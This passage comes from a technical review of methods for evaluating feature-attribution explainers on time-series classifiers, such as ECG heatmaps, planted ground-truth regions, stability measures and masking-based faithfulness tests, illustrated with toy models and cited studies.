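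This pattern comes from how the explainers calculate their scores. Integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zeros, a reading of exactly 0 always scores 0, even if the model depends heavily on its being 0. The ST segment lies close to zero and gets small scores, while the tall spike gets large ones. The SIGN version removes the advantage of height. Low correlation with height isn't enough, though, since the plain gradient has almost no correlation with it and still missed the ST segment.

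The heatmaps that follow the spike may be right that a low reading accounts for little of the change in output that integrated gradients divide up, but they are a poor guide for a doctor who wants to know which part of the beat to inspect. Gumpfer and colleagues state that they tested plausibility, not faithfulness. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) points out that overlap compares an attribution with an annotation without testing either against the model.

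The masks specify the moment in the heartbeat but apply to all leads, the channels of an electrocardiogram, so a heatmap gets full credit for highlighting the right moment in an uninformative lead. Ismail and colleagues found the same mistake, highlighting the right moment in the wrong channel, on planted data. The results depend less on where the masks begin and end. LRP with SIGN kept the best worst-case score when the boundaries moved by up to 20 time steps. At the widest setting, several of the spike-following explainers rose above chance, but only because the masks had grown to include the spike.

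In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues asked two experts to mark the important stretches of 20 recordings, half of them normal. The experts saw neither the original diagnosis nor the model's prediction. They marked each case twice, once on the ordinary 12-lead electrocardiogram and once on CineECG, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the electrical impulse's path through the heart. The model, which separates normal from abnormal recordings, was right 83 per cent of the time. For the comparison with CineECG, the researchers added up the model's attributions over the 12 leads at each moment and projected the totals onto the path.

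| Comparison, with integrated gradients | Dice | IoU | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-lead attributions, 12-lead marks | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Projected attributions, CineECG marks | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that the projection filters out noise and brings the attributions closer to clinical judgement. The Dice scores support this only weakly, because the researchers chose the explainer, the treatment of negative scores and the cut-off for "marked" to maximise Dice on the same 20 cases. Dice also has no fixed chance level. If the experts marked 39 per cent of a recording, a heatmap that marked all of it would score 0.56. The results for LIME and KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, suggest that the chance level was high. Their rank correlation with the CineECG marks was almost zero, yet one of them had a Dice score of 0.46.

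In the CineECG comparison, overlap was higher where the diagnoses differed (0.57) than where they agreed (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues take this as a sign that the explainer highlights the right region even when the classifier is wrong, and they recommend it for debugging. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 20 cases and the margins of error overlap. If it is real, a doctor should not trust a prediction more because its heatmap looks right.

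### Other explainers as the reference

Experts are expensive and sometimes unavailable, so researchers also compare explainers with each other, on the assumption that two explainers are more likely to be right if they agree. But explainers often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six explainers on four benchmarks, in which explainers that people treat as interchangeable had median rank correlations below 0.5.

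Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, measured how much explainers disagree on electrocardiograms. They reduced each of 873,710 recordings to one representative heartbeat and trained networks for nine diagnoses, ten per diagnosis with different random starting weights. They then applied 12 explainers to the 90 trained networks. The Pearson correlation between two explainers' heatmaps depended mostly on how closely related the explainers were. It reached 0.96 for GradientSHAP and a noise-averaged version of integrated gradients, which compute almost the same thing. It fell as low as 0.34 among explainers that use a baseline, and was uniformly low between explainers from different families.

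A low correlation need not mean that either explainer has failed. A gradient and a Shapley value are different quantities, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it would be strange if they agreed. Even one explainer can disagree with itself, as integrated gradients did on the ten-step series when the baseline changed from zeros to ones. The paper therefore recommends a short protocol before anyone reports a disagreement:

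1. Check that both explainers explain the same output and score inputs of the same size, for instance single steps or whole segments.
2. Compare their baselines and their rules for treating missing inputs.
3. Measure each explainer's approximation error by running it again with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a real disagreement only if these three checks reveal no difference.

High agreement is just as hard to interpret, because explainers can share a flaw. On ischaemia, eight of the 13 explainers tested by Gumpfer and colleagues gave the ST segment less weight than a random heatmap did. Several of them did so because they favour tall parts of the signal, so a majority vote could easily have rejected the few explainers that found the segment. Agreement between two explainers is good evidence only if they would make different mistakes. The 0.96 in the Arends experiment therefore adds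 almost nothing to the evidence from either explainer alone. Gumpfer and colleagues note a related limit of their comparison. If every explainer highlighted the same region outside the guideline, nobody could tell from the heatmaps whether the model had learned a shortcut or the explainers shared a bias.

Arends and colleagues also compared each explainer's attributions across the ten versions of a network. SmoothGrad had the highest correlation, at 0.82, and Guided GradCAM the lowest, at 0.29. They regard consistency across versions as a requirement for a reliable explainer, which is too strict because two networks with the same accuracy can rely on different inputs. For example, faithful attributions for the ten-step model and for its variant that uses steps 6 and 7 have no step in common.

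Their test with random weights is more revealing. They replaced the learned weights of a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the new heatmaps with the original ones. For most explainers the correlation fell to about zero. Some correlation remained for SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals), even after all the learned weights had been replaced. Part of SmoothGrad's consistency may therefore come from the shape of the heartbeat or the structure of the network, neither of which changes between versions.

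Löffler and colleagues ran a similar test with nine explainers on six public datasets and compared the heatmaps using structural similarity. LRP, Guided GradCAM and guided backpropagation often returned similar heatmaps after randomisation, while the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP passed. The plain gradient had partly failed the other version of the test, so the result depends on the network, the data or the measure.

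They also tested whether an explainer distinguishes between classes. They computed one heatmap for the model's most probable class and another for its least probable, then measured the cosine similarity between the two. A lower value is better here, because the evidence for one class should differ from the evidence for another. GradCAM, which derives a coarse heatmap from the activity in a network's later layers, separated the classes best. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation produced similar heatmaps for both classes.

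### Nearby series as the reference

The remaining kind of reference requires neither an expert nor a second explainer. Fouladgar and colleagues (2022) assume that close series with the same predicted class should have similar explanations. Their max short-term sensitivity is

MSS = max ‖g(x) − g(z)‖, over all close series z in the same class as x

where g(x) is the attribution for x and the double bars mean Euclidean distance. Lower is better. The close series are of two kinds, real neighbours from the training data and copies of x with random noise added to their later half. Max long-term sensitivity (MLS) is the same except that the noise goes into the earlier half. Two further measures, ASS and ALS, replace the maximum with an average, taken first within each kind of close series and then over the two kinds.

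They tested LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on the two affect datasets described earlier, in batches of 50 windows, with 20 neighbours and 20 noisy copies for each window. Integrated gradients and LIME had an average MSS below 1 on both datasets, while SmoothGrad's was about 12.5 on WESAD and 3 on MAHNOB-HCI. Integrated gradients and LIME therefore look far more stable, possibly because of the small attribution scores that Fouladgar and colleagues noticed.

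The ten-step model shows why scale matters. Take a nearby series in which steps 4 and 5 have a value of 0.9 instead of 1, and compare integrated gradients with two variations:

| Explainer | Scores at steps 4 and 5 | Scores for the nearby series | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.057 | 1 |
| The same scores times 100 | 40, 40 | 36, 36 | 5.7 | 1 |
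| 0.1 for every step of any series | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the scores by 100 makes the explainer look 100 times less stable without changing the relative scores. Cosine similarity removes that problem. No measure of stability can remove the problem in the last row, because an explainer that gives every input the same score explains nothing and is still perfectly stable for every series and every model.

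A faithful explainer sometimes has to be unstable. Suppose the model is p = 0.1 + 0.8 max(x4, x5), and steps 4 and 5 are 1 and 0.9 in one series but 0.9 and 1 in another that is otherwise identical. The two series are only 0.14 apart and have the same prediction. But the gradient is 0.8 at step 4 for the first and 0.8 at step 5 for the second, because the model has switched from one input to the other. The attributions are therefore 1.13 apart. An explainer that smoothed over the switch would get a better stability score even though it described the model less accurately.

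Some instability comes from the explainer. SmoothGrad and LIME use randomly perturbed copies of the series, so running either twice on the same series can give different heatmaps. When Fouladgar and colleagues halved SmoothGrad's noise on WESAD, its sensitivity fell. Löffler and colleagues also found low robustness for LIME and SmoothGrad, using a measure much like MSS, and suggest that SmoothGrad's added noise may compound. SmoothGrad was nevertheless the most consistent explainer in the Arends experiment, which varied the network rather than the series. The measure may also have contributed to this result, since the researchers smoothed every heatmap before using Pearson correlation, which ignores scale.

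Löffler and colleagues extend the comparison from near neighbours to all series in a class. They use dynamic time warping so that an explainer is not penalised when the same pattern occurs later in one series than in another. Guided GradCAM had highly stable heatmaps on every dataset, probably because of its coarse resolution, but it was among the explainers that failed their test with random weights. LIME passed that test but had unstable heatmaps. The researchers therefore warn that stability within a class is meaningful only if the explainer is already known to be faithful and the classes contain a recurring pattern. Recordings of engine noise, for example, may not contain one.

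### The Attribution Stability Indicator

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator*, combine a comparison of attributions with a masking test. They replace the highest-scored steps of a series x to get x′, run the explainer on both, and compute

ASI = ¼ [w₁b + w₂(1 − J) + w₃R(a, a′) + w₄(1 − R(x, x′))]

Here b is 0 if the predicted class changes and 1 if it doesn't. J is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class probabilities before and after, and ranges from 0 (no change) to 1. R is the Pearson correlation rescaled to range from 0 to 1, a and a′ are the two attributions, and the user chooses the weights w. A lower score is better.

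Despite its name, the indicator gives attributions a better score when they change. Schlegel and Keim want the explanations of different classes to form separate clusters, so a series that moves to another class should get a different attribution. Fouladgar and colleagues want the attribution to stay the same, but only while the class does, so the two demands are compatible in principle.

In the ten-step model, the gradient marks steps 4 and 5 of every series. Setting them to 0 lowers p from 0.9 to 0.1 and changes the predicted class. With the weights that Schlegel and Keim used for their main results (0.5, 1, 0.5 and 3), the gradient's ASI is 0.34. An explainer that always marked steps 9 and 10 would get 0.50. Those steps are already 0, so setting them to 0 changes nothing, and the ASI correctly ranks the gradient as better. The model uses the same two steps whichever class it predicts,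 so the gradient is right to return the same attribution twice, but it still receives the full penalty for doing so.

Explanation B has no score, because setting steps 4 to 7 to 0 leaves a flat series and Pearson correlation is undefined when either series is constant. A constant attribution has no score either, which is the only reason the indicator doesn't reward the explainer that gives every step 0.1. An almost constant attribution that kept its shape would get the worst possible value on the third term.

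Schlegel and Keim compared five gradient-based explainers on two sets of engine recordings and one of household electricity use. They gave three-fifths of the total weight to changing the series as little as possible. With these weights, GradientSHAP scored best on the electricity data, but the clusters they hoped for did not appear. They then tried weights of 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, and DeepLiftSHAP, another approximation of Shapley values, came first. Choosing the weights by looking at the clusters makes the indicator useful for exploring a dataset, but the resulting ranking is not independent evidence about the explainers.

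### Whether agreement helps readers

The obvious way to test an explanation is to give it to the person it is for. Tran and colleagues base their case on human perception but measure success by faithfulness and robustness instead, which is not unusual. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which only about 20 per cent of evaluations involved users and about 5 per cent involved real users doing real tasks.

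In *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues tested explanations of transformer models with 14 control-room operators at two industrial sites. They asked the operators to compare explanations and rate their satisfaction, and also measured forward simulatability, which is whether a person can predict what the model will do. The combination is sensible, because a satisfied operator may still be unable to predict the model. The researchers conclude that the three measures together give a many-sided picture of quality and relevance from the operator's point of view, but this does not establish that the explanations improved anyone's work.

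Kraft and colleagues measured how well eight sleep-medicine professionals marked arousals, the brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Each participant worked through about twelve hours of overnight recordings. They worked unaided, with a model that showed only its predictions, or with a transparent version. The transparent version showed attributions for the ten most important channels over 60 seconds, the model's confidence and its decision threshold. Participants had the model's help either from the start or afterwards, as a check on their own marks.

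When the model served as a check, the transparent version improved the marking of individual events by a median of about 30 per cent over the opaque one. It also took more time. Most participants preferred help from the start, which was faster, and seven of the eight would adopt the system with minor or no changes.

This result is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of the attributions, because the transparent version added three things at once. Seeing that the model's output was only just above its threshold may have helped participants more than any heatmap. The researchers also edited the attributions heavily for readability, removing negative scores and small positive ones. They report that people with the model outperformed people without it, but they measured performance against the clinical scoring on which the model was trained, so participants could improve simply by following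 the model more often.

*Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports usability studies in which clinicians found heatmaps "somewhat helpful", mostly for reassurance and seldom as a reason to change a patient's treatment. That reassurance is a doubtful benefit if heatmaps can overlap well with an expert's marks even when the diagnosis is wrong, as may have happened in the CineECG experiment.

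None of these studies varied how closely the explanation agreed with a reference. Baer, Zhang and colleagues did, by shifting heatmaps, and agreement clearly mattered to their readers. In that experiment, however, the reference was also the region that determined the answer, which is not guaranteed when the reference is a cardiologist's marks.

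## Whether a known or annotated region shows what the model used

Planted regions and cardiologists' marks both show where the evidence lies in the data. A model may rely on only part of that evidence, or on something else entirely. In the ten-step example the bump covers steps 4 to 7, but the model reads only steps 4 and 5. The choice of reference decides which explanation wins:

| Explanation | Precision, planted steps 4–7 | Recall, planted steps 4–7 | Precision, used steps 4 and 5 | Recall, used steps 4 and 5 |
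|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (steps 4, 5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B (steps 4–7) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C (steps 1, 4) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B scores higher than A when both are compared with the planted region, but compared with the time steps the model uses, A is perfect and half the steps in B are wrong.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two things that researchers call ground truth. One is the set of features responsible for the label in the data. The other is the set that influences the model's prediction, including any misleading correlation the model has learned. Faithfulness concerns the second set, but planted regions and expert marks represent the first. A low score against them can mean either that the explainer missed what the model used or that the model used something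 outside the region.

### Redundant evidence

Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need every planted input. Their accuracy threshold of 95 per cent gives little indication of how much of the planted region the network uses. In the Gaussian-noise version of their data, each planted reading is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class. A network that added up n of these readings and predicted the class from the sign of the total would be right with probability Φ(√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

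| Planted readings used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 92.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% |

A network can pass using only three readings, although a large box holds more than 875. A perfectly faithful heatmap for such a network would have a precision of 1 and a recall below 0.4 per cent. Trained networks probably use far more than three readings, but nobody knows how many. Ismail and colleagues note that some architectures use more of the available information than others, so some of the differences in recall that they found between networks may not reflect the quality of the heatmaps.

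Their small boxes reduce the redundancy but don't remove it, since even a box that covers 5 per cent of the grid holds 125 readings. The redundancy disappears only if the signal is so small that an accurate model needs all of it, as when the bump in the ten-step series consists of step 4 alone. The planted region then has to match what the model uses, but the task no longer resembles real recordings, which are full of redundancy.

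Ismail and colleagues also try to find out which inputs a network needs by replacing the highlighted ones with fresh draws from the background process, which they defined themselves. This check is sensible, but they still calculate precision and recall against the whole planted region and don't use the results of the check to correct that reference.

The same problem arises with networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. Faber and colleagues criticised comparisons with a known answer in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) and published three test tasks of their own. A graph can contain several patterns that each determine the label, and a network may learn any of them. Three of four datasets commonly used to test explainers for these networks have a second rule that also gives the right labels, and some architectures tend to learn it. An explainer that correctly describes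 such a network can get a bad score.

### Shortcuts and missing patterns

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose the machine that recorded the series with bumps also left a spike at step 10, and the model learned p = 0.1 + 0.8x10. A heatmap that marks only step 10 is correct, but its precision against the bump is 0. Heatmaps A and B have a precision of 1 even though they are wrong about this model.

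Annotated recordings may contain shortcuts, unlike synthetic series with a background of independent noise. This is a serious drawback, because people often want attributions in order to find shortcuts. A score that does not use a marked region can also measure evidence in the data rather than what the model used. For example, *EXCODER* (2026) scores highlighted subsequences by how well they align with the labels in the training data.

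Sometimes a model relies on the absence of a pattern. Given a series of ten zeros, the original ten-step model returns 0.1 for a bump, and therefore 0.9 for no bump, because steps 4 and 5 are both 0. A faithful explanation of "no bump" marks those two steps. But the planted region in this series is empty, so every explanation that marks anything has a precision of 0, and recall is undefined because it would require dividing by 0.

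Ismail and colleagues avoid this in most of their layouts by adding a signal for one class and subtracting it for the other, so that both classes have a region to find. Doctors can't do this when they annotate a heart recording. In atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, the small wave that normally precedes each spike is absent, so an expert would have to mark a stretch of the curve where nothing distinctive happens.

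### Evidence with no single location

Other labels depend on a property of the whole series, such as its frequency or its phase, which is the point in the cycle at which a wave starts. Consider a model that reads eight steps and returns

score = (x1 − x3 + x5 − x7)² + (x2 − x4 + x6 − x8)²

This measures how strongly the series contains a wave that repeats every four steps. The table shows two such series, one shifted a step later than the other, and their integrated gradients for a baseline of zeros.

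| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Attribution | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Wave, one step later | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attribution | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The model returns 16 for both series, and both sets of attributions add up to 16, as completeness requires. The model detected the same thing each time, yet the two heatmaps have no highlighted step in common. A planted region doesn't help here because the wave fills the whole series, so every heatmap, even a random one, has a precision of 1.

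Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, tested explainers on such latent features, which no single stretch of the series displays. They generated single-channel series by adding up sine waves and noise, and trained six networks on them. They applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP, and also used one network's built-in attention scores. In four of the ten experiments, the label depends on whether the series contains a short pattern that fills a fifth of its length. In the other six, it depends on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave.

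Schröder and colleagues report that the explainers systematically failed to produce relevant results when the label depended on a latent feature. Weak networks do not explain this failure. The convolutional network classified about 96 per cent of the series correctly in the frequency and phase experiments and 99.8 per cent in the amplitude experiments, but only 62 per cent in those with a short pattern. The clear exceptions are the plain LSTM and a second LSTM trained with saliency-guided training, which were close to guessing on phase, at 52 and 54 per cent. These two networks had learned little about phase that a heatmap could show.

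Calling some of these heatmaps failures may be too harsh. The integrated gradients in the eight-step example correctly show how each reading contributed to the score, but a table with one entry per time step can't represent "a wave that repeats every four steps". Schröder and colleagues seem to take a similar view, since they regard integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as candidates for redesign. For now, they recommend comparing a series with a similar one from the other class if the heatmaps don't single out a segment. One counterfactual method, Native Guide, correctly showed the differences in amplitude and phase. Where the latent model is known, they also suggest computing the relevant features first and training the network on those instead of the raw series.

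Time-frequency explainers change the table instead. *Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two classes whose important stretches of time coincide but whose frequencies differ, so a heatmap over time looks the same for both. The paper's framework, SpectralX, cuts the series into short overlapping windows and calculates the strength of each frequency in each window. It alters parts of this new table, converts the result back into a time series and runs the classifier on it. The classifier needs no changes, and the framework works with any explainer that alters inputs.

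The idea is sound, but the measured gain is small. Chung and colleagues averaged a faithfulness score over nine public datasets and three classifiers. Switching from the time domain to the time-frequency domain raised the score from 0.139 to 0.146 for LIME and from 0.135 to 0.143 for RISE, which scores inputs by masking random parts of them, but lowered it from 0.131 to 0.128 for KernelSHAP. The standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.06, so these changes could easily be noise. Perhaps frequencies added little because the labels in most of the nine datasets depend on shapes in time.

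*Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends attribution to other domains. In the frequency domain, researchers can plant a particular frequency and calculate precision in the usual way. The original objection still applies, because if a class has several characteristic frequencies, a network may use only one of them.

### The QRS interval as the correct answer

The objection matters in practice for heartbeat data. Oublal and colleagues tested TimeSAE on electrocardiograms used to detect arrhythmia. They took the QRS interval, the main spike of the beat, as the correct explanation, following Queen and colleagues, who introduced TimeX. They report that TimeSAE had a significantly higher AUPRC against this interval than the other explainers.

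According to the guidelines that Gumpfer and colleagues used, defining the spike as the relevant region makes medical sense for right and left bundle branch block but is wrong for ischaemia and atrioventricular block.

Even for bundle branch block, a network can use evidence outside the spike. The condition usually also alters the T wave, the slower wave that follows the spike, and a network might detect the condition from that wave alone. A faithful heatmap for this network would mark the T wave and so get a low score.

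The reverse error is also possible, because the QRS interval is normally the tallest part of the beat. An explainer that tends to follow signal height, as integrated gradients did in the comparison by Gumpfer and colleagues, can score well against a QRS reference whatever the network uses. A heatmap that copies the signal's absolute height would be a useful control.

Oublal and colleagues made sure that their models performed satisfactorily on test data before they evaluated any explanations. This shows that the models used some evidence in the data, but not that the evidence was in the spike. The paper also describes the correct features as those that change the predicted label, and we can't know that a fixed interval fits that description unless someone has tested it on the model.

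One possible check is to exchange the spikes between beats from two classes and run the model again, then exchange everything except the spikes. The QRS reference is justified for that model if the prediction changes with the spike, and wrong if it changes with the rest of the beat. The splices would have to be smooth, since a sudden jump, rather than the spike, might change the prediction.

### Finding out what the model uses

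The surest way to know which inputs a model uses is to write the model oneself, as Crabbé and van der Schaar did in their first test of Dynamask. The formula shows which readings enter the calculation, but not how much credit each deserves when either of two inputs alone could produce the same output, as in p = 0.1 + 0.8 max(x4, x5).

A formula also differs from the networks people want to explain. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that an earlier benchmark by Guidotti, which used rule-based classifiers instead of trained models, suits only explainers that work from inputs and outputs. A smooth formula also allows gradient methods, but it has no trained layers, so it cannot test how explainers such as layer-wise relevance propagation handle them.

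A second approach keeps the trained network but verifies that it depends on the planted signal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this for shortcuts. They added artefacts to partly synthetic data and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the artefact to a user who did not know what to look for, and found the explanations ineffective. Because the models were known to rely on the artefacts, the failure was due to the explanations.

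Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derive the whole reference from the trained model. They start from FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird pictures in which parts such as the beak, wings and tail determine the species. They then turn the pictures into time series in four steps.

1. They reduce each picture to a silhouette and remove species that differed only in colour, which leaves 47 of the original 50.
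2. They follow the outline of the silhouette and record the distance from each point to a fixed centre. The result is a series of up to 1,251 steps.
3. They delete one part from the picture, such as the wings, and convert the picture again.
4. They define the importance of part j as g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j), and every time step that belongs to the part gets this score.

In the original FunnyBirds framework, the training data include birds with missing parts, so that the altered examples resemble data the model was trained on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues intend their version to have the same property.

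Their classifier is poor, with an F1 score of 0.63, but they argue that this doesn't matter because the reference comes from the model's behaviour. They are right, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can be as faithful as an explanation of a correct one. Comparing explanations with a planted region cannot account for this.

They compared five explainers with this reference. One of them, T-SHAP, is a version of SHAP that scores windows of the series. The similarity measure, SIM, takes the smaller of the explainer's score and the reference's score at each step and adds these up, so a perfect match gives 1. AUC measures how well the explainer separates important steps from others, and random scoring would give about 0.5.

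| Explainer | SIM | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, window version | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, region version | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

No explainer comes close to a perfect match, and only RISE and LIME separate the important steps from the rest better than chance. The SIM values are hard to judge without a control. If the important parts filled half the outline and mattered equally, a heatmap with the same score at every step would get a SIM of 0.5, almost as high as RISE's.

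RISE may also have had an advantage because it masks broad, smooth stretches of the series and measures the effect on the prediction. The researchers obtained the reference in a similar way, and the reference gives every step in a part the same score. KernelSHAP gave separate scores to up to 1,251 steps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that this partly explains its result, as does the small set of background series they used to save computing time.

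The conversion to a time series may cause another problem. Removing a wing changes the length of the outline, so later points can move to different time steps, and part of the change in the prediction may come from this shift. The fixed centre keeps the distances comparable but does not prevent the shift, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues state that it keeps each time step at the same place on the bird.

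Removing one part at a time can also hide the importance of redundant inputs. In the model with the maximum, a reference obtained this way would give steps 4 and 5 a score of 0 each, although they are the only inputs the model reads. Similarly, if either the beak or the tail were enough to identify a species, both could appear irrelevant. Removing parts in combination would reveal the redundancy, and a bird with six parts has only 64 combinations to test.

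## Whether masking measures information or the reaction to an unnatural series

Deletion and retention tests need no marked region, but they require the model to classify an artificially altered series. If the probability of the predicted class falls, the model may have relied on the overwritten inputs. But the probability may also fall because the overwriting created a flat stretch or a sudden jump unlike anything in the training data, and in that case we learn little about how the model classified the original series.

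In practice, classifiers can react to the unnatural series itself. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* reports early experiments in which a classifier's probability dropped from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the changed steps were relevant. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary deletion score sometimes ranked completely random explainers above explainers whose output matched a known answer. This problem probably affects retention tests more than deletion tests, because keeping only a short highlighted section means overwriting nearly the whole series.

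### Strange inputs and leftover information

The ten-step model needs a small change to show the effect. Let the formula be

p = 0.1 + 0.4(x4 + x5)(1 − |x9 − x10|)

In the training data, steps 9 and 10 are always 0, so the last bracket is always 1 and the new model agrees with the old one on every real series. Replacing the value at step 10 with 0.4, the mean of the series, lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.58. An explanation that marks only step 10 thus has a prediction drop of 0.32, while explanation C, which includes one of the two inputs behind the prediction, has a drop of only 0.24. The new model's output does depend on step 10, but only for values that never occur there in real series.

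The opposite fault is a replacement that leaves some of the evidence in place. With the original formula, p = 0.1 + 0.4(x4 + x5), three common replacements give these prediction drops:

| Replacement | A (steps 4, 5) | B (steps 4–7) | C (steps 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mean of the series (0.4) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Straight line between the neighbouring steps | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

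The mean leaves a low bump, so every drop shrinks in proportion. The straight line is worse because it breaks the tie that A and B had with the first two replacements. For A, the line runs from 0 at step 3 to 1 at step 6, so steps 4 and 5 become ⅓ and ⅔ and half the evidence remains. For B, it runs from 0 at step 3 to 0 at step 8 and removes the whole bump. B therefore scores higher than A, although two of B's four steps have no effect on the model.

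The straight line also produces the smoothest of the three series, with no artificial jumps. Here, making a masked series look natural conflicts with removing the information from it.

### What to write in the gap

Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, compared the options for an explainer based on SHAP, which has to overwrite slices of a series just as a masking test does. They describe five replacements that try to carry no information and a sixth that deliberately inserts different information, by copying the slice from another real series. Suppose half the series in the ten-step dataset have the bump and half are flat. Deleting A then gives:

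| Replacement | Value at steps 4 and 5 | Prediction drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mean of the dataset at that time step | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean of the whole dataset | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Noise around the mean at that time step | 0.5 on average | 0.4 on average |
| Noise around the mean of the whole dataset | 0.2 on average | 0.64 on average |
| Another real series, drawn at random | 1 or 0 | 0 or 0.8 |

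The explanation and the model are the same in every row, so a prediction drop means little unless the researcher also reports the replacement.

Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that zeros can create large jumps at the edges of a slice, that none of the first five options removes all information, and that a model not trained on such fillers may respond to them oddly. A randomly drawn real series may be atypical, or so similar to the original that nothing changes, as in the last row when the draw contains a bump. Even a good draw shows only what distinguishes the original from that one series. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore average over several draws, ten in their experiments, and sample each class separately so that a common class doesn't dominate. They prefer real series if the dataset is fairly uniform, and synthetic fillers if it is varied or the results are unstable.

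They also describe an error that no filler prevents. If a model responds to the frequencies in a series, flattening a spike weakens some of those frequencies and changes the prediction. The spike then appears important, even though the model does not detect spikes.

Nguyen and colleagues took AMEE's four replacements from this list. All four are synthetic, so averaging over them doesn't correct for a referee classifier that reacts badly to fillers in general.

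### When the replacement decides the ranking

Schlegel and Keim, in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, tested seven explainers with 16 ways of replacing values on three public datasets. FordA and FordB contain sensor recordings with and without a fault, and ElectricDevices has seven classes. They overwrote the highest-scored 1 per cent of each series, then 2 per cent, and so on up to 75 per cent, and counted the series whose predicted class changed along the way, taking more changes as the sign of a better explainer.

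Which attribution method performed best depended on the value that replaced the masked points. On FordA, values far below the normal range changed the class of the most series. With these values, Saliency, a gradient method, changed 2,088 of the 3,601 series, and KernelSHAP changed 2,049. With zeros, occlusion performed best. On ElectricDevices, KernelSHAP did best with the highest value in the dataset as the replacement, while integrated gradients worked well only with the dataset's mean.

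Schlegel and Keim compare the extreme values on FordA to an adversarial attack, an input designed to fool a model, and accept that the result does not reveal how the model makes its decisions. The same doubt applies to some of their other high counts. On ElectricDevices, overwriting the steps chosen by KernelSHAP with the maximum changed the class of all but 20 of 8,926 series. This count may be due more to the maximum than to the choice of steps. Comparing it with the count for randomly chosen steps would settle this.

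On FordB, KernelSHAP changed 3,472 of 3,636 predictions, but only after replacing a large part of each series. Schlegel and Keim suspect that the network may have learned a shortcut, assigning a certain range of values to one class and everything else to the other. Their count fits this explanation poorly, because the two classes are about equally common and a series already in the catch-all class should stay there. Roughly half the predictions should therefore have stayed the same, but fewer than 5 per cent did.

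One control is to overwrite the lowest-scored steps as well and compare the effect with that of overwriting the highest-scored steps. Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022, *Perturbation Effect*) argued that the usual measure is misleading on time series because it ignores the lowest-scored steps. If a filler disturbs the model wherever it appears, an attribution looks excellent on the usual measure, but the degradation score, which is the difference between the two effects, stays near zero.

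An average degradation score can still hide differences between series. Suppose one explainer scores 0.8 on half the series and 0 on the rest, and another scores 0.4 on all of them. Both average 0.4, but only the second is reliable for a given series. Simic and colleagues therefore introduced the perturbation effect size, which measures how consistently an explainer separates important steps from unimportant ones across a dataset. It complements the degradation score, since an explainer might separate them consistently but only by a tiny margin.

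### One class responds and the other does not

This kind of inconsistency can depend on the predicted class. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on FordA, FordB, ElectricDevices and Wafer, a two-class dataset. They applied five explainers to 300 test series per class. They then overwrote up to half of each series, 2 per cent at a time, starting once with the highest-scored time steps and once with the lowest. For the new values, they used six standard replacements and a range of constants from −2 to 2.

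To show the difference between classes, they subtract a penalty from the mean degradation score. With two classes and full weight on the penalty, the formula is

adjusted score = mean score − ½ |score for class 1 − score for class 0|

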